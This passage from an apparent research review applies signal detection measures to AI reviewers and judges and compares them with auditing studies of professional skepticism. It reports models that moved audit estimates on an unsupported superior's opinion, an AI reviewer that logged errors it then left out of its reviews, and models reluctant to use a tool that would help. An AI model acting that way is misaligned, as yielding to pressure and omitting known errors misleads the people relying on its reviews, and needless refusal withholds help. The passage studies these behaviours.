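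The threshold, c, was higher with an earlier conversation than without one in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the difference was significant in 13. The change in sensitivity, d′, was not significant in any. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its hit rate from 96.9% to 95.7%, so c rose from −1.18 to −1.02 while d′ stayed at about 1.4. A small gain in sensitivity is still possible, because 13 of the 15 estimated changes in d′ were positive and the margin of error for d′ is twice that for c.

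The extra leniency was useful here. In the hand check of 50 of Ministral's false alarms, 82% were wrong, and only 16% were defensible as strict readings. None of the 21 complaints about arithmetic or algebra was defensible. In one wrong complaint, Ministral described a multiplication as correct and then objected to the units. A single author did this check, but a higher threshold is very likely an improvement for a reviewer that rejects 69% of correct solutions.

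In the main runs, the models did not reason before answering. With reasoning on, the false-alarm rates of the two Qwen models fell from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%. The earlier repair job still removed nearly a fifth of the remaining false alarms, and again c shifted while d′ did not. However, the average of the hit rate and the correct-acceptance rate no longer improved, perhaps because so few false alarms were left to remove.

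Mazaheri and Mazaheri selected these three models by checking, before the experiment, whether blunt hints to be strict or lenient changed each model's false-alarm rate. The hints didn't change the rate for two Gemma 4 models, so the main results exclude them. The earlier repair job had no clear effect on Gemma 4 26B and raised Gemma 4 31B's false-alarm rate by 1.6 points.

The result seems to contradict an earlier study. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for production. The models answered each question either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 others with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Temkit concluded that earlier answers make models more likely to answer "no" overall, and that a run of "no" answers has the strongest effect. If so, a model that has just found an error should reject more. But Ministral's false-alarm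 rate was 4 to 6 points lower after an episode on a flawed solution than after one on a correct solution.

But Temkit's paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. By its formula, "no" became about 11 points less common after mostly "no" answers, and "yes" about 5 points more common after mostly "yes" answers. A follow-up experiment on word probabilities is consistent with the formula. In both models tested, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, either kind of history raised the probability of "yes". If the formula is right and the paper's description is wrong, both studies found that models become more lenient after judging other items.

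### Disagreement without evidence

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) studies a more direct kind of pressure. Eight models, in 12 set-ups with different reasoning settings, play a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one case, management has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expects about $1.95 million to go unpaid. The model gives its own estimate, then learns that someone thinks it is too high or too low and that there is no further information.

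The person who disagrees is the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Wang ran 9,050 follow-ups, including neutral requests to confirm the estimate. The table shows the average change for six of the set-ups, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. Positive numbers mean the estimate moved away from management's figure.

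| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Colleague: "too high" | Colleague: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | +16 | 0 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | −4 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −14 | +13 | −12 | +4 |
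| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | −52 | +39 | −17 | +29 | 0 | +2 |

The GPT-6 models and Opus moved mostly toward the more cautious figure, whereas Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved toward the partner's figure whether it was more or less cautious. In most set-ups, the CFO's attempts to lower the estimate failed. The reviewer from another firm had at least as much influence as the colleague, so the models seem to discount the views of people with a stake in the result rather than those of outsiders.

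Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the CFO hint at a job. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, these hints reduced movement by 5.8 points on average, and the models often called them a threat to the auditor's independence. But the hints also praised the model's work, and an early version of the irrelevant remark that merely implied approval had a similar effect on Opus, Sonnet and the GPT-6 models. The career offer may therefore not be what reduced movement in those models.

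These cases have no correct estimate, so the experiment can measure how far estimates move but can't give d′ or c. It can still compare the effects of opinion and evidence. When management supplied three supporting documents, Sonnet's first estimate was 44 points closer to management's figure, and Gemma's was 51 points closer. The partner's unsupported statement that the estimate was too high moved Sonnet by 20 points and Gemma by 52, so a superior's opinion affected Gemma about as much as the documents did.

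### Whether the threshold belongs to the situation or the model

One reading of these experiments is that a reviewer has a different threshold for each situation rather than a single threshold of its own. Qwen3-Next rejected 25% of correct recommendations with labeled excerpts and no account of checking, and 98% with unlabeled excerpts and a detailed account. Any single false-alarm rate for Qwen3-Next would therefore depend on the test as much as on the model.

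Another reading is that each model has its own characteristic response to the situation. The accounts that led Qwen to reject nearly everything had little effect on the two Claude models. The five models also kept the same order, from most to least ready to reject unlabeled correct work, with no account and with the fullest one: Qwen, MiniMax, Gemma, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. This is some evidence of a stable difference in strictness, though it comes from only 19 similar tasks.

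In people, both readings seem to be partly true. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* reports an experiment in which participants tried to detect targets. Their average c was −0.13 when the instructions stressed catching targets and 0.73 when they stressed avoiding false alarms, with similar d′. Individual shifts ranged from 0.23 to 1.54, and a person's threshold under one instruction poorly predicted their threshold under the other. But *Criterion shifts change the pattern of output interference* cites work by Layher and colleagues in which how far each person shifted was consistent across tasks. So a person's tendency to adjust may be more stable than the threshold itself.

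Some AI judges look consistent in this way too. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate answers with and without seeing what other AI agents had said about the question. Of four small, old models among the six, Mistral 7B rated the same answer higher when the other agents were right and lower when they were wrong, on all three sets of questions. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite on all three. Qwen2.5 7B was less consistent, with almost no shift on one set and a shift like Mistral's on the other two.

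In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges that label chatbot requests as safe or unsafe. Broadly the same judges changed their verdicts most often on both datasets after receiving an explanation of unfamiliar terms. The researchers describe this sensitivity to context as inherent to the judge, but a judge that answers erratically will also change many verdicts on every dataset. The judge that changed most, Nemotron-safety-guard, did so even when the explanation was irrelevant, so part of this apparent sensitivity may be unreliability.

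Alloula and colleagues also changed the definition of "unsafe". The judges that adapted most to one new definition tended to adapt most to another, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. But they weren't reliably the judges that responded most to explanations, which is evidence against a general trait of being easily swayed.

The results for Gemma 4 31B are an even better reason to doubt such a trait. Mazaheri and Mazaheri dropped the model because no hint about strictness changed its false-alarm rate on mathematics. In Wang's experiment, the partner's unsupported opinion moved it more than it moved any other model. The tasks and the kinds of pressure were very different, so how easily the model is swayed may depend on whether it is checking a proof or estimating a reserve.

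Even if an AI judge responds consistently to pressure, an update might change that response. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that strictness and the ability to separate good work from bad can change independently when a judge is replaced, and that newer judges aren't predictably stricter or more lenient. Users would have to repeat the measurements for each new version.

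## What auditing's skepticism scales measured and predicted

Auditing researchers have also long asked whether readiness to doubt comes from the reviewer or the situation. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use them. Professional standards require auditors to be skeptical. Researchers call a person's lasting tendency to doubt "trait skepticism" and doubt prompted by the situation "state skepticism". They have built questionnaires to measure the trait, then checked whether high scorers behave more skeptically.

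### How suspicious an auditor should be

*A study of auditors' skeptical characteristics and their relationship to skeptical judgments* (Quadackers, 2009) explains that international standards require auditors to keep an open but questioning mind and to judge evidence critically. They must watch for evidence that contradicts other evidence, and can't accept weak evidence just because the managers seem honest.

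The standards are less clear about what the auditor should assume at the start. Under neutrality, the auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Under presumptive doubt, the auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise, as forensic accountants do. American standards state the neutral position explicitly, as the international standard on fraud did until 2005. In 2000, an American panel on audit effectiveness recommended that auditors adopt the forensic view.

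Neither position is stated as a probability, which makes them hard to compare. If neutrality is taken literally to mean even odds that a manager's explanation is false, it can be the more suspicious of the two. Suppose that 5% of explanations are false, and an auditor finds evidence that is four times as likely if the explanation is false. The chance that it is false is then about 17%. An auditor who started at even odds would put it at 80%, while one who presumed some dishonesty and started at 20% would put it at 50%.

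Some of the dispute may really be about consequences, since a missed fraud can do enough harm to justify investigating managers who are probably honest.

The case for more skepticism also relies on a sample of only failed audits. Beasley and colleagues (2001) examined fraud-related cases brought by the American securities regulator and found too little skepticism in 60% of them. Like a benchmark without error-free controls, this sample can't show how many successful audits had just as little skepticism, or how much needless work more skepticism would cause.

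### Two questionnaires

Hurtt published the most widely used skepticism scale in 2010, drawing on philosophy, auditing standards and earlier research. It covers six characteristics. A questioning mind, suspension of judgment and the search for knowledge concern how people examine evidence. Interpersonal understanding concerns the motives and integrity of those who provide it. Self-confidence and self-determination concern the willingness to act on the evidence.

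On Hurtt's scale, people rate 30 statements about themselves, such as "I take my time when making decisions", from one to six. Eight items are reverse-scored, and totals range from 30 to 180. *The link between trait and state professional skepticism* (Khan and Oczkowski, 2021) found an average score of 135 across studies, close to Hurtt's averages of 133 for students and 139 for professionals. These averages are well above the midpoint of 105, perhaps because it's fairly obvious which answers are flattering.

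The psychologist Julian Rotter published the other, much older scale in 1967 to measure how far people expect they can rely on what others say. Its items cover parents, salespeople, judges, politicians and the news media. When inverted, so that low trust counts as high skepticism, it measures doubt about other people. In *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) used the inverted scale to represent presumptive doubt and Hurtt's scale to represent neutrality.

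| | Hurtt's scale | Inverted Rotter scale |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 30 | 25 |
| Possible scores | 30–180 | 25–125 |
| Average score | 135 | 75 |
| Internal consistency (alpha) | 0.68–0.97 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Studies that used it | 35 | 4 |

These figures come from Khan and Oczkowski's review. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the answers to a scale's items hang together. In its simplest form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

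α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Hurtt's scale has an average Cronbach's alpha of about 0.85, which is good by the usual standards. But with 30 items, an average correlation of only 0.16 between items produces that figure, so a high alpha doesn't show that all the items measure the same thing. *An empirical evaluation of future auditors in the U.S.A. and India* (Dickey, Bell and Beldona, 2022) found three dimensions in the scale instead of Hurtt's six.

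Alpha also doesn't show that a score is stable, since it is calculated from one sitting. Boritz and colleagues (2018) tested both scales on 275 Canadian undergraduates, varying the risk in an audit case and the order of the tasks. According to Khan and Oczkowski's summary, the timing of the questionnaires made no difference, as the researchers had expected. Contrary to their expectations, the scales' results differed with the level of audit risk, and the scores seemed to depend on when the students took a separate test of their willingness to take risks. Both results are a problem for measures of a lasting trait, which shouldn't depend on the case or the order of the tasks.

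### Which scale predicts doubt

Quadackers had 376 auditors from the four biggest firms in the Netherlands assess a client's explanation for an unexpected change in its accounts. The auditors estimated how likely the explanation was to be right and how likely fraud was, listed other possible explanations, and budgeted hours for further work. They also filled in Hurtt's scale, Rotter's trust scale, one measuring the need for quick answers, and one measuring the sense of control over events. Of the four, Rotter's had the most significant relationship with skeptical judgments.

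Quadackers and colleagues found something similar in 2014 with 96 auditors from one of the firms, ranging from seniors to partners. The inverted trust scale predicted skeptical judgments better than Hurtt's scale did, particularly when the client had weak safeguards against error and fraud. Because the standards call for more skepticism at such clients, the researchers conclude that the finding supports presumptive doubt.

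That conclusion goes too far. Unsurprisingly, people who distrust others in general also distrusted this client, and they would presumably have done so whether or not its explanation was true. A higher estimate of fraud is more skeptical, but it is more accurate only if there is more fraud. In signal detection terms, the trust scale may predict an auditor's threshold without predicting sensitivity.

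Among 291 of the auditors in the dissertation, those in higher ranks were more trusting, yet partners made the most skeptical judgments. Neither view of the trait explains this well. Quadackers suggests that senior auditors learn to gather evidence cautiously, and that this caution makes up for their greater trust.

### A weak link to conduct

Khan and Oczkowski collected 72 correlations between trait scores and skeptical judgments or actions from 14 studies. Of these, 55 were positive and 17 negative. The simple average was 0.14, or 0.11 when weighted by precision.

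These correlations are very small. With a correlation of 0.14, about 54% of the auditors in the top half on the questionnaire would also be in the top half on conduct, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish significant results lowered the correlation to about 0.03, and the 54% to about 51%.

The correction is debatable, because a different version gives 0.07 and the signs of publication bias disappear once the analysis allows for differences in study design. But even the uncorrected average would be of little use for deciding which auditors to hire.

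Measurement error only partly explains why the correlation is weak. Correcting for the questionnaires' imperfect reliability raises the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.155. The measures of conduct are also unreliable, since many studies observe each person on only one case, and Khan and Oczkowski lacked the information to correct for that. If the reliability of those measures were as low as 0.4, the true correlation would be about 0.155 ÷ √0.4 ≈ 0.25, which is still modest.

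A bigger problem is that the measures of conduct in the listed studies include auditors' income, their ethical judgments and how supported they felt by the partner in charge. None of these involves finding a misstatement, so the average is a poor estimate of how well the scales predict detection.

Khan and Oczkowski also disagree with Quadackers and colleagues about the two scales. Studies that used Rotter's scale had correlations about 0.08 lower than the others. Khan and Oczkowski take this as support for Hurtt's scale, but the difference is not significant under their most cautious method. Quadackers and colleagues compared both scales on the same auditors and the same case, which is better evidence than a comparison across 14 very different studies, at least for predicting who will express doubt.

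Whichever scale is better, internal consistency doesn't show that a scale predicts behavior, because people can answer 30 questions about themselves very consistently without behaving as their answers suggest. A questionnaire given to a language model would also have to be both internally consistent and predictive of the model's behavior.

### Who finds the errors

In the study closest to a planted-error test, Hurtt, Eining and Plumlee planted inconsistencies in workpapers, the files in which an audit team records its evidence, and had auditors review them. The 2008 version had 83 American auditors. Those who scored high on Hurtt's scale found more of the inconsistencies and thought of somewhat more alternative explanations, but Quadackers notes that they found fewer mechanical errors.

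High scorers may have focused more on whether the evidence made sense and less on routine checking, since a greater readiness to object should have helped them find more errors of every kind. A checklist produced a similar pattern in AI reviewers of scientific papers, raising their hit rates for mathematical errors and lowering them for general ones.

IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, summarised a later version of the experiment in a review of research from 2013 to 2015. The workpapers covered debt and inventory, and auditors who scored higher on trait skepticism again detected more inconsistencies. The reported results count only problems found, so they don't distinguish better judgment from a lower threshold for flagging problems.

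A different kind of task does penalise indiscriminate suspicion. In *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Cognitive Performance in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (Peytcheva, 2014), 78 students and 85 auditors chose the evidence needed to test a manager's claim. The task is based on a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Suppose the claim is that every recorded sale has a signed delivery note, and there are four files: one for a recorded sale, one for an order that never became a sale, one with a delivery note and one without. Only the recorded sale and the file without a note could prove the claim wrong, so asking for all four files is usually scored as a wrong answer.

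Scores on Hurtt's scale predicted performance among the students but not among the auditors. An instruction to be skeptical also helped only the students. Among auditors, higher scores for search for knowledge were associated with better performance, while higher scores for self-confidence were associated with worse performance. Hurtt's scale adds these scores together, so their effects can cancel out in the total.

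Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, studied a training practice in which some international firms tell junior auditors their Hurtt scores and urge low scorers to be more skeptical. In the experiment, participants filled in the scale and a week later examined two discrepancies in receivables, the money customers owe a company. Auditors check receivables by asking customers to confirm what they owe, and a reply that doesn't match the books may indicate fraud or just a payment in the post.

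The training as a whole led participants to take more skeptical actions and made their judgments more accurate. But its two parts did different things:

| | Skeptical actions | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Telling participants their score | More | No improvement |
| Urging them to be more skeptical | No change | Improved |

Telling people their scores seems to have changed their threshold, because they did more work without judging any better. Prompting them to be skeptical seems to have improved their sensitivity, which is surprising for a plain instruction. However, two discrepancies per person is a very short test, and an action can be worthwhile even when it finds nothing. The scores did not predict how skeptically participants behaved, so the firms may have been giving their staff misleading feedback.

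None of these studies appears to have measured false alarms in a way that would yield d′ and c. Carpenter and Reimers (2013) may come close, since IFAC reports they found that when a partner stressed skepticism, audit managers identified fraud risks more effectively and efficiently, and chose relevant tests. Greater efficiency presumably means the managers wasted less effort on harmless matters, but it isn't a false-alarm rate.

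### How the situation changes the trait's effect

Audit firms have to hire skeptical people if skepticism is mostly a trait, but they can also change working conditions if the situation can arouse it. Robinson (2011), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Goal Framing and Time Pressure*, built a separate scale for state skepticism, the kind a situation arouses, and found that trait and state both influenced skeptical behaviour. Auditors under more time pressure had lower state skepticism. This matters because firms set tight time budgets and collecting more evidence takes time.

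Later work by Robinson and colleagues, also summarised by IFAC, found that auditors with low trait scores reacted more strongly than high scorers when the risk of misstatement rose. Differences between auditors should therefore shrink in risky audits, but Quadackers and colleagues found that the trust scale predicted judgments best in those audits. Quadackers had noted that both patterns are plausible. Obvious risk might make everyone cautious, or it might give suspicious auditors something to act on, while no one worries much about a safe client. The results may also differ because Hurtt's scale measures a different trait from distrust of other people.

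A prior risk assessment can also change auditors' behaviour. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* (Payne and Ramsay, 2005), auditors who started with a low assessment of fraud risk were less skeptical during the audit than those who knew nothing about the risk. A calibrated reviewer should respond the same way if the assessment is sound, because a lower prevalence of fraud calls for a higher threshold for flagging it. Lower skepticism becomes dangerous when the assessment is wrong and makes the auditor less likely to notice evidence against it.

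The link between trait scores and skeptical behavior also depends on experience. Sargent (2015), another study in IFAC's review, compared how auditors at different career stages reacted to clients' explanations. Those with low or average trait scores were very skeptical as beginners, less so in mid-career and very skeptical again as experienced managers. Those with high scores started out less skeptical and became steadily more so. A firm that used the scale to pick its most skeptical recruits could therefore end up with people who react less skeptically than those it rejected, at least for the first few years.

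### From doubt to action

Nelson (2009) proposed a model that explains why a trait might have so little effect by itself. In the model, an auditor receives evidence and judges the risk that something is wrong. Knowledge, traits and incentives shape that judgment, and experience and training affect it by adding to knowledge. If the auditor judges the risk to be high enough, they act, for example by asking for more documents. The outcome becomes new evidence and adds to the auditor's experience.

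Knowledge in this model includes recognising patterns that suggest an error and knowing how often such patterns turn out to be harmless. Suppose a company supports its year-end stock figure with a receipt for goods that arrived in January. Goods normally count only if they belonged to the company by the end of the year. A suspicious auditor who doesn't know this rule has no reason to object, while a more trusting one who knows it will see the problem immediately. Personality questionnaires measure only doubt, but detecting errors also depends on knowledge.

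Khan and Oczkowski list the average Hurtt scores in Robinson and colleagues' samples as 146 for graduate students, 140 for undergraduates and 131 for practising senior auditors. The students described themselves as more skeptical, but it would be odd to expect them to find more misstatements than the senior auditors.

Incentives can keep an auditor from acting on a problem they have already noticed. Behn and colleagues (1997) found that clients were less satisfied with more skeptical auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may not pursue a doubt. The model therefore separates failing to notice a problem from noticing it and doing nothing. The same difference appeared when an AI reviewer logged errors that it left out of its reviews. Training in accounting might fix a failure to notice problems but would do little about a failure to act on them.

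Khan and Oczkowski found that traits correlated more strongly with actions than with judgments, by about 0.13. The difference isn't significant under their most cautious method, but it doesn't support the idea that traits affect actions less because more things can intervene before an action. The result is compatible with Nelson's model, in which traits also affect whether a judgment leads to action.

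By Nelson's definition, skepticism shows in judgments and decisions that reflect a heightened view of the risk. Quadackers objects that this defines an attitude by its effects. If a high estimate of risk is skepticism by definition, researchers can't treat it as independent evidence that a skeptical attitude changes behaviour. The definition also makes an auditor who overestimates every risk look ideally skeptical.

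### Mindset and attitude

Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, argue that researchers should stop treating skepticism as a fixed trait and measure mindset and attitude, which both depend on the situation. A mindset is a way of processing information. Researchers can study it by recording whether an auditor looks for evidence against a claim, notices inconsistencies and stays open to new facts. A mindset tends to carry over from one task to the next, but a new task or instruction can change it.

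An attitude is an evaluation of something specific, such as the company's revenue figure or the documents behind it. It includes feelings as well as beliefs, because an auditor who feels uneasy about a figure may keep checking it even after judging the risk to be low. Careful thinking changes how risky a figure seems, and a sense of risk prompts more careful thinking.

Researchers blame the weak predictions of Hurtt's scale partly on its general items. An auditor can sincerely agree that "learning is exciting" and still not ask for a bank statement in a particular audit. Psychologists find that attitudes predict behaviour better when both concern the same object and setting, so questions about a particular client's evidence should predict what an auditor does better than questions about learning.

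That is plausible, but their paper proposes measures without testing whether they predict better. More precise measures may also be less general. Auditors' answers about whether the evidence for a figure is sufficient will probably predict whether they collect more of it, because the question and the action are nearly the same thing. But those answers may predict very little about what the auditors will do at the next client, which is what a measure of disposition is for.

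Nolder and Kadous also leave open how much skepticism is best. They assume that regulators and firms usually worry about auditors having too little, but warn that research on getting auditors to demand more evidence may raise the cost of audits without improving them.

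## Disposition or skill: what the scores can and cannot establish

Planted-error tests have an advantage over the questionnaires used in auditing because they record what a reviewer does rather than how it describes itself. But a reviewer that rejects readily on one test doesn't necessarily have a lasting tendency to doubt, since it may be responding to that test's subject, wording or scoring.

### What would count as a disposition

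If testers rank several reviewers by their threshold, c, from most to least ready to reject, and the ranking reflects dispositions, it should stay the same when testers switch to an unlike task, reword the request or repeat the test months later. It shouldn't simply follow d′. It should also predict which reviewers will reject most on a new task. The thresholds themselves can change as long as the order doesn't. For example, every reviewer might be stricter with contracts than with proofs, but the strictest on proofs should also be the strictest on contracts.

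The condition about d′ is needed because c partly depends on it. If two reviewers have the same false-alarm rate, the one with the higher d′ catches more flaws, so its c is lower and it looks more inclined to reject. If they have the same c, the one with the higher d′ raises fewer false alarms, so ranking by false-alarm rate makes it look less inclined to reject. Testers should therefore compare reviewers with similar d′, or check that c and the false-alarm rate rank them the same way.

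Three other explanations could account for a stable-looking ranking on a single test. More capable reviewers may see more flaws. A reviewer may know one field well and object to anything unfamiliar in another. Or reviewers may interpret the request differently: when asked to "check this," one may look only for fatal errors while another lists every imperfection. Each explanation predicts a different result when the test changes.

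| Explanation | Order on an unlike task | Order among reviewers with equal d′ | Order after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| General ability | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| Task knowledge | Changes with the field | Disappears within each field | Stays |
| Response to instructions | Stays if the wording does | Stays | Changes |

### Splitting up the variance in c

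To tell these apart, testers can give the same reviewers several tasks in several wordings and treat each measured threshold as a sum:

c = average + reviewer + task + reviewer-by-task + wording + residual.

The reviewer term is how far a reviewer's c lies from the others' across all tasks. The task term covers anything that moves every reviewer together, including the choice of planted errors, which shifts c even when the reviewers haven't changed. The reviewer-by-task term is a reviewer's extra strictness or leniency on one task. The residual is chance variation. With enough data, testers should also separate out how differently reviewers react to each wording, because the instruction explanation predicts such differences.

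For the scores to show a disposition, the reviewer term must be large compared with the reviewer-by-task term. The task term can be any size. In the invented figures below, the reviewers rank in the same order across tasks.

| c | Proofs | Code | Papers | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Reviewer Q | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Reviewer R | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
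| Task's average | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

P's average is −0.4 and code's is 0, so the two terms together predict −0.4 for P on code. The actual figure is −0.5, which leaves −0.1 for the reviewer-by-task term and chance. Over all nine cells, the squared deviations from the overall average add up to 1.96. Reviewers account for 0.96 of that (49%), tasks for 0.96 (49%), and the reviewer-by-task term and chance together for 0.04 (2%).

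In the second table the order reverses between proofs and papers.

| c | Proofs | Code | Papers | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reviewer Q | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Reviewer R | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Task's average | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The total is now 1.56. Tasks account for 62% of it, the leftovers for 38% and reviewers for none. Of the reviewers, P rejects proofs most readily and papers least readily, so calling it a skeptical reviewer would be wrong.

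The proofs column is the same in both tables, so somebody who tested only proofs would see P as the strictest reviewer either way. Adding a second set of proofs wouldn't help. Two mathematics benchmarks usually share a subject, a format and a scoring rule, so ability, knowledge of mathematics and each reviewer's reaction to the prompt would all keep the order stable between them. Three reviewers will also rank in the same order on two tests one time in six by chance.

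Estimates of c are noisy too. If a reviewer catches 90% of 100 flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of 100 correct ones, its c has a margin of error of about ±0.24. The c values of two such reviewers need to differ by about 0.33 before the difference can be distinguished from noise.

A test of a single reviewer can't supply a reviewer term, and Zhu shows how easily a statistic can hide this. KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the constructed science answers and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

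### A strictness signal inside mathematical verifiers

If a model has a general readiness to reject, researchers might find it inside the model. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this readiness in models that check solutions step by step, writing a paragraph about each step.

The researchers began with 500 flawed solutions and had the model check each one 16 times. They kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted in full and sometimes rejected at the right step. For each, they recorded the model's internal activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step. They averaged the activations from runs where it went on to reject the step, then subtracted the average from runs where it accepted the step. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and adding it at every paragraph break makes the model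 stricter. They built a second direction from 500 correct solutions to make the model more lenient.

On one part of ProcessBench, the strict direction cut Qwen3-8B's acceptances of flawed solutions by up to a third, and the lenient direction cut its rejections of correct ones by up to 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each direction improved one kind of verdict and worsened the other. The strict direction contrasts catching an error with missing it, so it could have captured better detection, but better detection alone would not have made the model reject more correct solutions.

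To avoid this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a solution is correct, then applies the strict or lenient direction accordingly. A 20-billion-parameter verifier then located 37% of first errors on Hard2Verify, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81% of correct solutions, up from 76%. Both figures rose because the classifier adds evidence about the solution, so this result doesn't measure strictness.

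Both tests are mathematical, and so are the solutions used to find the directions. The researchers picked those solutions to match each test in type and difficulty, and they steered twice as strongly on ProcessBench's two easier sets as on its two harder ones. Nobody has reported how the same direction affects a review of code or a contract.

A prompt that told models to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible" improved scores on ProcessBench but not on Hard2Verify, even though both test mathematics. Its effect also varied by model. On grade-school problems, Qwen3-1.7B located only 4 percentage points more of the errors with this prompt, while its rejections of correct solutions rose from 3.6% to 23.3%. Qwen3-8B improved about as much at locating errors, but its rejections of correct solutions rose only from 3.6% to 5.7%. A ranking of these two models by strictness would depend on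 the prompt.

### Severe graders

The closest thing to a full variance breakdown comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. All 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a leaderboard based on correlation would not show this difference.

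| Source of variation in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Grader | 16.7% |
| Grader-by-topic | 1.0% |
| Grader-by-essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated grading | 7.8% |

The grader term is nearly 17 times as large as the grader-by-topic term, which implies a correlation of about 16.7 ÷ (16.7 + 1.0) ≈ 0.94 between graders' severity on one topic and their severity on another. Sampling temperature also had little effect, as setting it to zero moved no grader's average by more than 9 points.

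That looks a lot like a disposition, but eight essay topics in one language, graded with one rubric, are about as alike as two sets of proofs. Changing more of the test weakens the pattern. Sunkavalli measured agreement between orderings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Rewording the Portuguese rubric gave a τ of 0.89, which for 11 graders means that 3 of the 55 pairs swapped places. On a second collection of essays, in English, rewording gave a τ of 0.56, or 12 swapped pairs.

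Going by the paper's average severities, 19 of the 55 pairs of graders switch order between the Portuguese and the English essays. That is a Kendall's τ of 0.31, which could easily be chance with 11 graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most severe grader of the Portuguese essays but only the sixth most severe of the English ones, where Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most severe. Sunkavalli concludes that severity "is not a stable trait of a judge across corpora". Language, rubric, scale and essay type all changed at once, so the cause is unclear, but the rubric is a good candidate. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Portuguese essays moved some graders almost as much as switching to the English essays did.

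Severity also shifted with every change of version. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points more severe from 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova Lite became 125 points more lenient. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service, so some of this could come from how the service ran them, though the effect on a user is the same. Any disposition a grader has is specific to its version, and the provider of Sonnet 4 withdrew access to that version halfway through the study.

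Severity in grading also differs from readiness to reject flawed work. A grade places an essay on a scale, and there is no answer key to check it against. A grader can take 150 points off everything and still fail to notice a false claim. The severe graders may even be lenient with the worst work. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 216 points below the human scores for the best fifth but 62 points above them for the weakest fifth. Part of that is a statistical artefact of sorting essays by an imperfect human score. After a correction using a second human rater's scores, the pattern held clearly on two of the four English sets, vanished on one and reversed on the fourth.

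With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores passed them. Correcting the model's average score with 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%. A habit of scoring low is skepticism only in a weak sense if a user can undo it by adding a constant.

### Thresholds on unlike tasks

Comparing c between tasks is awkward because the planted errors differ. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of when models should use a tool. They scored every question by how much the tool would help. A humidifier, for example, helps a very dry room and harms a damp one. A fixed rule computes the score, and zero marks the boundary between help and harm for every model. A model's threshold is the score at which it answers yes half the time.

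The researchers could measure the threshold well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. Nearly all of the reluctant models they retested stayed reluctant when the question was rephrased in five ways. But some of them may just be biased toward answering "No". To check, the researchers also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant acting. If a model's real threshold is T and its bias toward "No" adds b, the ordinary question gives T + b and the reversed one gives T − b, so averaging the two recovers T. Of 16 models, four had almost no reluctance beyond this bias, and the other 12 were still reluctant. Testers of AI reviewers could do the same by asking both whether a solution is correct and whether it is wrong.

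The threshold was stable under rewording but predicted little on other benchmarks. Its correlation with c was near zero on three other benchmarks about when to act. On a fourth it was 0.51, but that rests on only three models. Sensitivity was a much better predictor, agreeing with d′ on three of the four. So on these tasks, ability carried over from one test to the next much more than readiness to act did.

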